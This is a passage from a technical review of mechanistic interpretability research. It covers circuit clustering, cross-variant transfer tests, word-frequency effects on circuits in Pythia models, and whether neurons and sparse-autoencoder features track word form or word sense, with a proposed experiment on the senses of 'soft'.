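1. Score every edge on each prompt separately. This gives each prompt a long list of numbers, about ten thousand for GPT-2 small and a million for Llama-3.1-8B.
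2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score. Replace the scores with 1 for marked edges and 0 for the rest.
3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts vary most.
4. Group the prompts with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The number of groups can come from the gap statistic, which compares how compact the clusters are with what randomly scattered points would give.
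5. Run ordinary circuit discovery on each group, which yields one circuit per cluster.
6. Test every circuit on new prompts of every kind, and check what each cluster contains.

On datasets that mixed whole tasks, every cluster in all three models contained prompts from only one task, although the procedure had no task labels. The circuits it found mostly worked on their own task and failed on the others. As a control, Rai and colleagues split the same prompts at random into groups the same sizes as the clusters. In GPT-2 small, the circuits from the random groups stayed faithful on both tasks, as expected of merged circuits.

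The method worked less well within a single task. The gap statistic split the data too finely, giving a median of ten clusters for two or three variants, so Rai and colleagues set the number of clusters to the known number of variants. Clustering then separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. Between 87% and 100% of their prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. The cluster circuits divided the variants clearly in four of the seven pairs and weakly in a fifth, while circuits from random groups did so in two. For the other pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

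### What else can separate the clusters

A clean split between clusters of prompts doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in mechanism. In Llama, clustering perfectly separated sums written in symbols from sums written in words, such as "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" But on each kind of prompt, the circuit found for the other kind scored within 0.03 of the circuit found for that kind. The clusters may reflect differences in wording, or the model may have two structurally different circuits that compute the same thing.

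Clustering can also miss a real difference, because step 2 discards the sign of each score.

The result also depends on the attribution method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching, on six tasks. Circuits from the two methods for the same task had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. A group of prompts that appears with only one method is therefore weak evidence about the model.

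The size of the units can also affect how similar the prompts' circuits look. When the units were whole attention heads and MLP layers, a median of 89% of a single prompt's EAP-IG circuit recurred in at least half of the task's prompts. But most of those units served other tasks too. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. When the units were individual neurons, the circuits were much more specific, but the recurring share fell to 4%. Clustering on whole components could therefore make all prompts look alike, and clustering on neurons could make each one look unique. DCD-Cluster uses edges, which lie between these extremes because one head can belong to two circuits through different connections.

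### Prompt families in the indirect-object task

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) shows, in a study of name order, how much the choice of unit can hide. It traces a circuit for one prompt at a time, which is also the aim of *Query Circuits* (2025). Its method, ACC++, starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit and works backwards. For each attention head, it identifies which earlier components caused the head to attend where it did, and along which directions they wrote. The method needs one run of the model and no counterfactual prompt.

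Researchers traced circuits for prompts from a set of 3,000, which combined two name orders with 15 wordings, and then clustered the circuits. GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clean clusters, one for each name order. Pythia-160M's circuits clustered by wording, and Gemma-2 2B's did not divide sharply by name order or wording. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* calls such groups prompt families.

Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small copies the right name to the answer in both families, but it receives different signals in each. If the giver comes first, as in "Jack and Kelly", several earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and this mark guides the head's attention. If the recipient comes first, that cue is missing, and the head's attention depends on more general structural cues. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive.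 A diagram of components alone would show the same head in the same role in both families. The clusters became more distinct as the researchers moved from components to edges, and then to edges with directions.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that Franco and colleagues didn't test whether one family's circuit works on the other family's prompts. Rai and colleagues report such a test in their tables for name order in GPT-2 small, although they used circuits from EAP-IG. On giver-first prompts, the recipient-first circuit scored 0.52, compared with 0.85 for the giver-first circuit. On recipient-first prompts, the giver-first circuit scored 0.55, close to the recipient-first circuit's 0.59. Ablating each edge directly gave the same asymmetry. The results therefore look more like one-way transfer between the families than two separate mechanisms.

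### Trying the method on "soft", "light" and "old"

None of these circuit studies tested word senses, so using DCD-Cluster on word senses is only a proposal. Evidence from the word "light" gives it some indirect support. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) ablated neurons that respond to one sense of the word, and the damage was 12 times more specific to that sense than the damage from ablating neurons that don't distinguish the senses. A model with such neurons might also have partly separate circuits for each sense.

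Each word needs its own dataset, because a pool of all three would probably split by word. For each word, a researcher could combine two senses, ten cue nouns per sense and ten wordings, which gives 200 prompts. The cue comes first, as in "For a suitcase, the opposite of light is" or "For a man, the opposite of old is". The researcher should keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly, and use different nouns in the test prompts. Each prompt's score is its right answer minus an unrelated foil, which stays the same for both senses. If the foil were the other opposite, the scores for "hard" minus "loud" and "loud" minus "hard" would differ mainly in sign, and step 2 discards signs.

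The researcher then pools the two senses, clusters the prompts without sense labels, and adds the labels afterwards. An invented result for "soft" might look like this:

| | Texture prompts | Sound prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 92 | 11 |
| Cluster 2 | 8 | 89 |

The clusters agree with the senses on 181 of 200 prompts, or about 91%. The next step is to count how the prompts for each wording and each noun divide between the clusters. Each wording has ten prompts per sense, so if the clusters follow sense, its prompts should divide about evenly. If most of a wording's prompts fall into one cluster, the clusters probably follow the wording.

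The cue is harder to rule out, because "pillow" and "voice" could separate the prompts whatever adjective follows. One control is to repeat the experiment with "beautiful", whose opposite is "ugly" for both nouns. If those prompts split just as cleanly, the clusters for "soft" may reflect only the topic. The answer word could also produce the clusters, since it always changes with the sense. Prompts such as "For a voice, the opposite of quiet is" offer a partial check. Their answer is also "loud", but the model doesn't need the voice cue to settle the sense of "quiet". If they cluster with the sound prompts for "soft", that cluster may reflect the answer or the topic and reveal little about how the model resolves the ambiguity.

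After these checks, the circuit from each cluster has to face new prompts of both senses, alongside circuits from many random splits.

| Do the clusters match the senses? | Does each circuit work on the other sense? | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No, in either direction | Two mechanisms, which a pooled circuit would merge |
| Yes | In one direction | A shared route with extra parts, a partial overlap, or one weak circuit |
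| Yes | In both directions | Probably one mechanism, with clusters that follow the cue or the answer |
| No | Not informative about the senses | The same edges serve both senses, or another property of the prompts dominates |

In the last case, the senses could still differ in what the edges carry, as the two name orders do at head 9 in GPT-2 small. Repeating the clustering with directions as well as edges would test that.

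The pool should exclude prompts without a cue. *DifFRACT* (2026) traced an image-generation model's response to the prompt "a bat" and found features for animals, baseball and parties active together, although all five images showed a flying bat. "The opposite of soft is" could likewise activate both senses of "soft" at once, and grouping prompts cannot separate two mechanisms that run on the same prompt.

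## Finding out whether different circuits are different mechanisms

To avoid a merged circuit, a researcher might extract one circuit for "soft" from texture prompts and another from sound prompts. Even if the two circuits have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.4, they may not be different mechanisms. A second circuit extracted from new texture prompts might differ from the first texture circuit just as much. The difference could also come from word frequency, since "loud" is rarer than "hard" in ordinary text. If either explains the difference, reporting two mechanisms would be a spurious split.

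### Copying common and rare words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested the effect of word frequency with a copying task whose rule is the same for any words. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target, much as "A B C D … A B C" should lead to "D".

They sorted words by frequency in The Pile, the public text collection used to train the Pythia models. They took 703 lowercase words from each of four frequency bands, with the same mix of word lengths in each. A control condition drew on all four bands in proportion to frequency. For each of the five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, sampling new words and prompts each time, for a total of 75 circuits.

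Their extraction method, ACDC, tries replacing the activation on each edge with its counterfactual value and removes the edge if the output changes by less than a set threshold. They chose each model's threshold on the control condition and used it for every band, so differences between bands can't come from different thresholds.

The circuits differed by band. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. The gap was small in all five models (0.013 to 0.032) but statistically distinguishable from zero in each. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger. Circuits from the two rarer bands transferred better in Pythia-1.4b, reaching 92.1% accuracy on the more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Together, these results look like evidence of separate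 mechanisms for rare and common words.

### What the extra edges do

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested what the differing edges contribute. They started with a core of edges shared by all five conditions, added the edges found in only one band, and measured accuracy in every condition. Edges that do something specific to rare words should improve accuracy on rare words but not on common ones.

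transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

In Pythia-1.4b, the band-specific edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the other conditions, a transfer efficiency of 0.97. The lowest transfer efficiency was 0.81, in the 70M model. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03. The band-specific edges were also unstable, since only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three extractions from their band.

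The core's accuracy depends on how strictly the core is defined. In Pythia-1.4b, edges present in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, but edges present in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70M parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in every condition is too strict when extraction is noisy, because each additional circuit can eliminate useful edges.

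The added edges still helped their own band slightly more than the others, by 0.016 to 0.029, and the difference was statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the counterfactual activations, because it disappeared when they set the missing activations to zero. This is weak evidence for the three largest models, where zeroing reduced the gain from the added edges to 0.004 or less on any band. Replacing activations with their averages also left no significant difference, but transfer efficiency in Pythia-1.4b fell to 0.66. The added edges may therefore be slightly specialised, though most of their effect helps every band.

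Frequency did have one clear effect on processing. Measured with the logit lens, predictions settled later for rare words, at 78% to 90% of the model's depth, compared with 61% to 72% for common words. So if "loud" emerges a few layers later than "hard" in an antonym experiment, the delay alone is not evidence of a separate mechanism.

### Swapping internal states

Bayat Makou and colleagues also used interchange interventions, a form of patching that tests whether an internal state from one prompt has the same effect in another. They copied the residual-stream vector at the final position from a source prompt in one band into a prompt from another band, then checked whether the model gave the source prompt's target word. At the best layer, it did so at least 94% of the time in models of 160M parameters and above. Success rates for swaps within a band and between bands differed by at most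 0.4 percentage points.

This evidence is weaker than the edge tests because the best layer was late, and in Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m it was the last. As with the late patches on "bank", a swap there would succeed even if the model had computed the two answers by unrelated mechanisms. A test on "soft" would be more informative in the middle layers, before the answer is complete.

### A second task and a positive control

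The same team repeated the main edge tests on subject–verb agreement, extracting another 75 circuits. The model had to choose "is" or "are" to match the subject when a nearer noun was plural and the subject singular, or the reverse. Across three bands matched for word length, transfer efficiency was 0.94 to 0.99, and edges shared by at least three of the five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

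Some of the copying results didn't recur. Circuits for rare nouns weren't consistently larger, and in four of the five models the better direction of transfer was reversed. This suggests that circuit size, rather than a general property of rare words, caused the lopsided transfer in the copying task.

These results would be weak evidence if the tests always indicated a single mechanism. To rule this out, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt, the cue, determined which rule applied. One rule was to find an earlier occurrence of the final token and copy the token after it. The other was to ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the final token in a table memorised during training.

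In six of the seven models that learned both rules, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not the memorised table, and ablating the MLPs did the reverse. So the team knew before extracting any circuits that these six models had two mechanisms.

| Models and conditions | Jaccard, same condition | Jaccard, different conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
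| Pythia-70m, frequency bands | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1.4b, frequency bands | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.97 |
| Six small models, two rules | 0.789 | 0.211 | −0.06 |

Overlap between conditions is low in both of the last two rows. In Pythia-1.4b, repeated extractions from the same band overlap almost as little as extractions from different bands, and the edges transfer between bands. In the small models, overlap falls sharply between the rules, and edges from one rule don't help with the other.

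The positive control shows that the tests can detect two well-separated mechanisms. A pretrained model's routes for texture and sound would probably overlap more, and whether the tests would detect a partial separation is unknown.

### Testing only the edges in the circuit

The result of a transfer test also depends on which edges stay active. In edge-level evaluation, only the edges in the circuit carry clean activations. In source-level evaluation, a component with at least one edge in the circuit keeps all its outgoing edges, including those the extraction method rejected.

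For example, suppose the model handles texture by sending the outputs of a head H and an MLP layer X directly to the final logits, but handles sound by sending H's output into X first.

| Edge | In the texture circuit | Needed for sound | Active at edge level | Active at source level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H → logits | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| X → logits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| H → X | No | Yes | No | Yes |

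At edge level, the texture circuit fails on sound prompts because it lacks the edge from H to X. At source level, that edge stays active because H has another edge in the circuit. The texture circuit then seems to transfer to sound prompts, although it doesn't contain the route they need.

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this effect on the strict core, the edges found in all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4b, the core reached 12% accuracy at edge level and about 97% at source level, a rise of 85 percentage points. The smallest rise was 22 points, in the 70M model. They consider source-level evaluation more common, so a published faithfulness score may apply to a much larger circuit than the one in the diagram.

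Circuits also seem more reproducible when the units are larger. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports Jaccard similarities of 0.80 to 0.92 between repeated extractions when the units are whole components. Its circuits recovered at least 91% of the behaviour when counterfactual activations replaced those in the rest of the model, but between 24% and 100% when zeros replaced them. Scores for two senses are therefore comparable only if both tests use the same units and the same replacement.

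### Why repeated extractions disagree

Some of the disagreement is statistical. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation was about half the mean with exact patching and often exceeded the mean with attribution patching. A cut-off turns small errors into differences in which edges the circuit includes. If the cut-off is 0.100, an edge scoring 0.101 enters the circuit and one scoring 0.099 doesn't, but a new sample of prompts could easily reverse them.

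When they bootstrapped 100 new datasets, the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56 across three models and three tasks. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. But many of these circuits were poor, since their top answer differed from the full model's on 44% of prompts on average. Better circuits may be more stable. Pythia-1.4b's copying circuits also have similarities far below 0.8, yet those from the same band work equally well on one another's prompts. The 0.8 threshold is a reasonable test of whether a circuit diagram is reproducible, but it can't show whether two circuits use different mechanisms.

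Better scoring can remove some of the noise. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by its average gradient over several steps. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) instead multiplies the change at each step by the gradient at that step and adds up the results. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 3 and then back to 2, with a gradient of 1 in the first step and 0 in the second. EAP-IG gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, while the new method gives 3 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 3, which is the actual change in output. Over repeated samples, the new method's circuits overlapped with each other about as much as EAP-IG's did, or more.

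Even a circuit with a perfect score might not be unique, because a model can contain several circuits that reproduce the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) listed every possible circuit in a tiny network trained on XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly and, for each circuit, an average of about 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates. They note that language models may behave differently, since the networks they studied had only a few neurons.

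Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar problem in GPT-2. They extracted one circuit for the indirect-object task, then searched for a second with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, a Jaccard similarity of 0.041. With all edges outside it set to zero, each circuit still scored the right name above the other name on every prompt.

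However, choosing the better of two names is an easy test. Chen and colleagues also ran a different pruning method with two objectives. The lowest similarity between runs was 0.064 when circuits only had to predict the right name, and 0.340 when they had to match the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary. Some of the apparent freedom to find different circuits therefore comes from using too easy a test. A study of "soft" that checks only whether the circuit ranks "hard" above "loud" would have the same weakness.

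### Do the two findings on transfer conflict?

The word-frequency results seem to contradict those of Rai and colleagues, who found that only 43 of 136 pairs of task variants transferred in both directions. But the two studies differ in several ways.

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Rai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Word frequency | Syntax, complexity or subject matter |
| Discovery method | Mainly ACDC | Mainly EAP-IG |
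| Circuit size | About 3% to 31% of edges on the copying task | 5% of edges |
| Models | Pythia, 70M to 1.4B | GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Main score | Accuracy | Recovered logit difference |

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a failure. In Pythia-1.4b, copying circuits averaged 88% accuracy on their own condition, but those from the more common bands reached only 71.7% on rarer words. Rai and colleagues would probably count this as one-way transfer, because they allowed only for the noise from resampling the test prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the drop to smaller circuits. Differences in circuit size can't explain Rai and colleagues' one-way results, because all their circuits for a given model were the same size.

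The discovery method doesn't seem to explain the difference. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their copying analysis with EAP-IG, the advantage on a circuit's own band never exceeded 4.6 percentage points.

The 5% limit on circuit size may have caused some of the failures Rai and colleagues reported, because a circuit that lacks much of its mechanism can fail on a new variant for that reason alone. At the size of the ACDC circuits, EAP-IG circuits in Pythia-1.4b reached only 2% accuracy, and they needed five times as many edges to reach 60%. The threshold mattered less with ACDC, where changing it enough to make circuits two or three times larger or smaller altered transfer efficiency by at most 5.5 percentage points.

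The studies used different models, but some evidence suggests that this isn't the main reason either. Wu and colleagues compared circuits across prompt templates in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, one model from each study, and found that different templates activated different circuits. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, circuits from two groups of templates had almost no edges in common. This suggests that even a model that treats rare and common words alike can respond to changes in wording, although measuring overlap is not the same as testing transfer.

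The results most likely differ because the studies varied different things. The copying study kept the rule and the template fixed. Rai and colleagues included a very similar task, continuing a repeated list, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions. Most of the transfer failures in their study came from other changes, such as asking about a different object in a list. The findings are therefore largely compatible, but a firm conclusion would require running both designs on the same model.

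Neither study is enough to predict the result for "soft". Prompts about texture and sound can use the same wording and ask for the same relation, as the prompts in different frequency bands did. But the two senses require different knowledge and different answers, which is closer to a change of subject matter.

### A cross-sense transfer test

No published study seems to have extracted separate circuits for two contrasts of the same word. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) looks for antonym circuits with prompts such as "The sky was bright, far from", but its published examples give each word only one opposite. Scott and colleagues patched between senses of one word without extracting a circuit for each. The following procedure adapts the tests above to "soft":

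1. **Match the prompts.** Use the same wordings for both senses, with cue nouns of similar frequency placed before "soft". Keep only prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. **Extract at least five circuits per sense.** Take a new sample of prompts each time, and keep the method and circuit size fixed.
3. **Measure the noise.** Test all the circuits for one sense on the same new prompts for that sense, and record how much their scores differ.
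4. **Build a faithfulness matrix.** Test every circuit on new prompts of both senses, at edge level. Add circuits from an unrelated task and random sets of edges of the same size.
5. **Compare circuits on the same prompts.** For sound prompts, subtract the score of the texture circuits from that of the sound circuits, then do the reverse for texture prompts.
6. **Test the shared edges.** Keep the edges that occur in most circuits for each sense, and check whether they work alone. Then add the edges specific to one sense and see whether they help with the other.

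The answers have to be "hard" and "loud", so they can't be matched for frequency. Researchers can instead estimate the effect of frequency by running the same test on two other words that have one opposite each, choosing them so that their opposites differ in frequency about as much as "hard" and "loud" do. If the circuits for those words transfer just as badly, the result for "soft" is no evidence that its senses use different mechanisms.

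If a model favours a word's more frequent sense by default, as *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* found for artificial homonyms, its circuit for the rarer sense of "soft" may contain extra edges that override that default.

The unrelated circuits in step 4 show how much of the score comes from general-purpose parts. Li and Subramani found that most components shared between tasks in Llama-3.2-3B were MLP blocks, and that the few shared attention heads had general roles.

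Five extractions also allow a simple significance test. Each extraction round produces one texture circuit and one sound circuit. If the senses make no difference, swapping the two labels within a round shouldn't matter. Three rounds give 2³ = 8 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/8, or 0.125. Five rounds give 32 ways, which lowers it to about 0.03. Bayat Makou and colleagues used this kind of test for agreement and recommend at least five extractions for models with a billion or more parameters.

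### Two constructed results

Suppose the texture circuits have an average faithfulness of 0.92 on texture prompts. On sound prompts, their average falls to 0.88 in one hypothetical case and to 0.30 in another. In both cases, circuits for the same sense differ in faithfulness by up to 0.05 on the same prompts.

| Circuits | Prompts | Small drop | Large drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | Texture | 0.92 | 0.92 |
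| Sound | Texture | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Sound | Sound | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Texture | Sound | 0.88 | 0.30 |

When the drop is small, the texture circuits score 0.91 − 0.88 = 0.03 below the sound circuits on sound prompts, and the sound circuits score 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02 below the texture circuits on texture prompts. Both differences are within the noise, so the scores don't support reporting two mechanisms, even if the circuits share few edges.

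High transfer scores don't prove that there is only one mechanism either. If circuits from an unrelated task also score 0.85 on sound prompts, a score of 0.88 mostly reflects general-purpose parts. Large circuits might also transfer because each contains both mechanisms. Testing circuits with fewer edges would make this less likely, provided each circuit still works on its own sense.

With the large drop, the shortfalls are 0.60 on sound prompts and 0.57 on texture prompts, more than ten times the noise. This is strong evidence that the circuits do different things. It doesn't show that the sense of "soft" causes the difference, because the cue nouns and the answers changed too. The controls with "beautiful" and "quiet" from the clustering experiment also apply here. If the circuits for "beautiful" transfer between pillows and voices while those for "soft" don't, the topic alone is unlikely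 to explain the difference.

The fall from 0.92 to 0.30 doesn't by itself show that the texture and sound circuits are different mechanisms. If the sound circuits had scored only 0.33 on their own prompts, the texture circuits would have trailed them by just 0.03, and the low scores would show that the method had failed to find a good circuit for sound. If the sound circuits had scored 0.90 on texture prompts, transfer would have failed in only one direction, which wouldn't establish two separate mechanisms.

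### Differences that edges can hide

Even full transfer between the senses would leave two kinds of difference undetected. The first is a difference in the token positions where the model uses an edge. ACDC, as Bayat Makou and colleagues used it, keeps or removes an edge at every position at once. A model might use the same edge at "pillow" for texture and at "soft" for sound, and the circuits would still transfer perfectly. In the copying task, they found only slight differences between bands in how attribution was spread over positions. But they checked only the five repeated words and didn't search for a separate circuit at each position.

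The second kind of difference is inside the components. An edge from an MLP layer carries the combined output of thousands of neurons, so two senses could use different neurons and still share every edge. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a reason to expect this with antonyms. It analyzed 54 antonym prompts in several languages on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found neurons in the middle layers that represent the quality on which a word and its opposite differ. For "soft", that quality would be texture in one sense and loudness in the other. If separate neurons in the same layer represent texture and loudness, a study would have to test individual neurons or learned features to find the difference.

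## Checking whether neurons and learned features track the word or its meaning

A neuron that responds to "soft" after "pillow" but not after "voice" would be a good clue that the model handles the two senses differently. Many neurons that respond to the word will be less selective. A neuron that is active for both a bank that lends money and the bank of a river may simply respond to the word "bank". Both uses enter the model as the same token, and the early layers process that token before the model has determined its sense. The usual measures of polysemanticity count the two uses as unrelated concepts, and researchers tend to attribute the overlap to superposition. But a neuron that responds to the word detects only one thing, and a model might have such neurons even if it had enough neurons to represent each concept separately.

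### Word form against meaning

In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa measured how much of the overlap comes from the word itself. They used SemCor, a collection of 37,176 sentences in which people have marked WordNet senses, and picked 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses. They compared the MLP activations at the target word for four kinds of sentence pair.

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
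|---|---|---|
| Same word | Both: "bank" twice, each time beside a river | Word only: "bank" for money and "bank" beside a river |
| Different word | Meaning only: "bank" and a synonym | Neither: "bank" and an unrelated word |

Averaging the similarity of the activations for each kind gives the lexical contribution ratio:

ratio = (word only − meaning only) / (both − neither)

If word form and meaning add separate amounts of similarity, w and m, the ratio becomes (w − m)/(w + m). It is 0 when the two contribute equally, 1 when word form contributes everything, and negative when meaning contributes more. Word form's share of the similarity is then (1 + ratio)/2. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.735 in the first layer, a share of about 87%, to 0.290 in the last, just under 65%. Averaged over layers, word-only pairs were more alike than meaning-only pairs in all nine models, which had between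 110 million and 70 billion parameters.

Some of this is inevitable because the embedding table gives both uses of a word the same vector. In GPT-2, the ratio for those raw vectors is 0.713. The first layer raises it slightly, but the second already reduces it to 0.629, so most of the network weakens the effect of word form.

Reading direction probably matters too, since a left-to-right model can't use a cue that comes after "bank". BERT, which reads in both directions, had a lower ratio than GPT-2 in every layer. But ELECTRA also reads in both directions, and its ratio fell to 0.250 in the middle and rose again to 0.542 in the last layer, so reading direction can't be the whole explanation.

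The study excluded adjectives and used senses that are far apart in WordNet. So the "light" in its ablation results is a noun or a verb, not the adjective whose opposites are "heavy" and "dark". None of its results cover senses as close as those of "soft".

It is also unclear how many supposedly polysemantic neurons the confound explains. Ait Hou and Hwa report that about 57% of the input pairs that activated such neurons shared a word, though they don't present this as a general rate. But about 60% of the sentence pairs they built share a word. If the 57% figure comes from those pairs, a neuron that fired at random would produce about the same percentage. Under their corrected measure, which discounts neurons that detect a particular word, an average of 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 no longer counted as polysemantic. They consider this a lower bound because the correction covers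 only the 50 strongest detectors for each word.

### Features that blend senses

Many researchers study learned features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to represent activations using a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature will stand for one concept. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18% to 32% of the features active for an ambiguous word in GPT-2, and 19% to 36% in Pythia-410M, responded about equally to both senses. A bigger dictionary didn't help. The share in GPT-2 averaged 26.3% with 32,000 features and 27.6% with 128,000, and it was higher with the larger dictionary at four of the five layers tested.

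Equal activity on both senses of a word shows only that a feature doesn't separate them. Such a feature isn't necessarily a fault in the dictionary. The activations contain the word's identity, so a feature for "bank" in any sense is a correct entry. Other features may respond equally because they track grammar or position.

Feature 5132, from layer 8 of GPT-2, responds about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell". An automatic system labelled it "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". Ait Hou and Hwa reject the label and conclude that the feature encodes word form. They are probably right about the label, since the feature is active on 47.5% of all inputs, far too many for such a narrow category.

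That figure is also evidence against their own interpretation. A word-form feature should be active for one word, or a few with similar spellings, but this one is active for more than half of the 407 words. Knowing whether it is on or off gives at most 1 bit of information, and identifying one word among 407 takes about 8.7 bits. Its exact activation strength could carry more, but a feature that responds similarly to "foot" and "church" more likely tracks something general, such as position in the sentence.

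### Selecting and testing on the same sentences

To classify individual neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa define a sense selectivity index:

SSI = |mean activation for sense A − mean activation for sense B| / pooled standard deviation

A neuron counts as sense-selective if its index is above 2, and as sense-blind if its index is below 0.5 and it is more active than the median. In each layer of GPT-2, between 0.7% and 0.9% of neurons are sense-selective.

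Each sense had 5 to 15 sentences, with an average of 10.3. If activations are normally distributed, a neuron with no real preference has about a 1.3% chance of exceeding 2 with five sentences per sense, and about a 0.03% chance with ten. If words were spread evenly between 5 and 15 sentences per sense, about 0.2% of neurons would exceed 2 by chance, roughly a quarter of the number found. Most of the sense-selective neurons may therefore reflect a real preference, but those for the words with the fewest sentences are doubtful.

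The threshold for sense-blind neurons is much easier to meet by chance. With ten sentences per sense, a neuron unrelated to the sense will have an index below 0.5 about 72% of the time. Without using sense labels, Ait Hou and Hwa identified neurons that detect a particular word, and found that 67.3% of them were sense-blind. That percentage means little unless it is compared with the percentage among neurons in general.

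The researchers then replaced groups of neurons with their average activations and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less accurately. Specificity is the difference between the changes in perplexity for a word's two senses. The test covered 53 words in GPT-2, with 142 neurons in each group.

| Neurons ablated | Specificity | Change for sense A | Change for sense B |
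|---|---|---|---|
| Selective for A | 0.66 | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for B | 2.52 | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Random | 0.32 | −0.64 | −0.32 |
| Sense-blind | 0.24 | −0.07 | +0.17 |

The paper describes sense-selective ablation as 6.6 times more specific than sense-blind ablation. That figure is the average specificity for the two senses, (0.66 + 2.52)/2 = 1.59, divided by the sense-blind value of 0.24. The ratio is 2.8 for sense A alone and 10.5 for sense B. Random neurons are a fairer baseline, and they were more specific than the sense-blind ones. The neurons for sense A are only about twice as specific as random neurons. Removing random neurons also changed the perplexity for sense A more (0.64) than removing the neurons selected for sense A did (0.55).

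The ratios for single words are even less stable, because some denominators are close to zero. For "match", sense-blind ablation had a specificity of 0.010, so the reported 5.5-fold difference amounts to about 0.05 points of perplexity.

Another concern is that Ait Hou and Hwa may have used the same sentences to select the neurons and to test them. They trained simple classifiers to distinguish the senses using each group's activations, and tested each classifier on one sentence left out of its training. Accuracy was 91.1% for sense-selective neurons, 68.9% for random ones and 41.9% for sense-blind ones. They call 41.9% "near chance", but it is below the 50% that guessing would give, and selecting neurons with the test sentences could explain why.

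Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 and 3 in two sentences about texture, and also 1 and 3 in two sentences about sound. The averages are equal, so the neuron counts as sense-blind. Now leave out the texture sentence with a 3. The remaining texture sentence has a 1 and the sound sentences average 2, so a classifier that picks the sense with the nearer average assigns the left-out sentence to sound. It makes the same mistake with each of the four sentences, so its accuracy is zero. Scores below chance are therefore to be expected if the researchers chose the neurons using all the sentences, including the one left out. Choosing neurons this way would also inflate the 91.1%.

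A test on another dataset supports this suspicion. On 20 ambiguous nouns in Wikipedia sentences, classifiers using GPT-2's sense-blind neurons reached 83.6%, compared with 89.8% for the most selective quarter of neurons and 88.3% for all neurons. Some of the 83.6% may come from guessing a word's more common sense, but the gap between the groups is still much smaller than in the first test.

The best evidence for distinguishing sense-selective from sense-blind neurons comes from held-out sentences, where GPT-2 favoured words that fit the right sense 73% of the time. Ablating sense-selective neurons lowered this rate by 8 percentage points, while ablating sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than 1. The difference may be smaller in larger models. Ablating sense-selective neurons changed the output three to five times as much as ablating the other groups in models of up to 345 million parameters,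 but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models of 12 and 13 billion.

### Removing the word from the activations

If word form causes so much overlap, removing it should make shared meaning easier to detect. Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted the average activation for a word's synonym from the average for the word itself, which should leave mainly the difference in form. They used principal component analysis to find the main directions among these differences and removed those directions from the activations. The gap below is the similarity of word-only pairs minus that of meaning-only pairs.

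| Dimensions removed | GPT-2 gap | GPT-2 ratio | Pythia-1B gap | Pythia-1B ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.65 | 0.097 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.047 | 0.41 | 0.033 | 0.29 |
| 50 | −0.028 | below 0 | −0.032 | below 0 |

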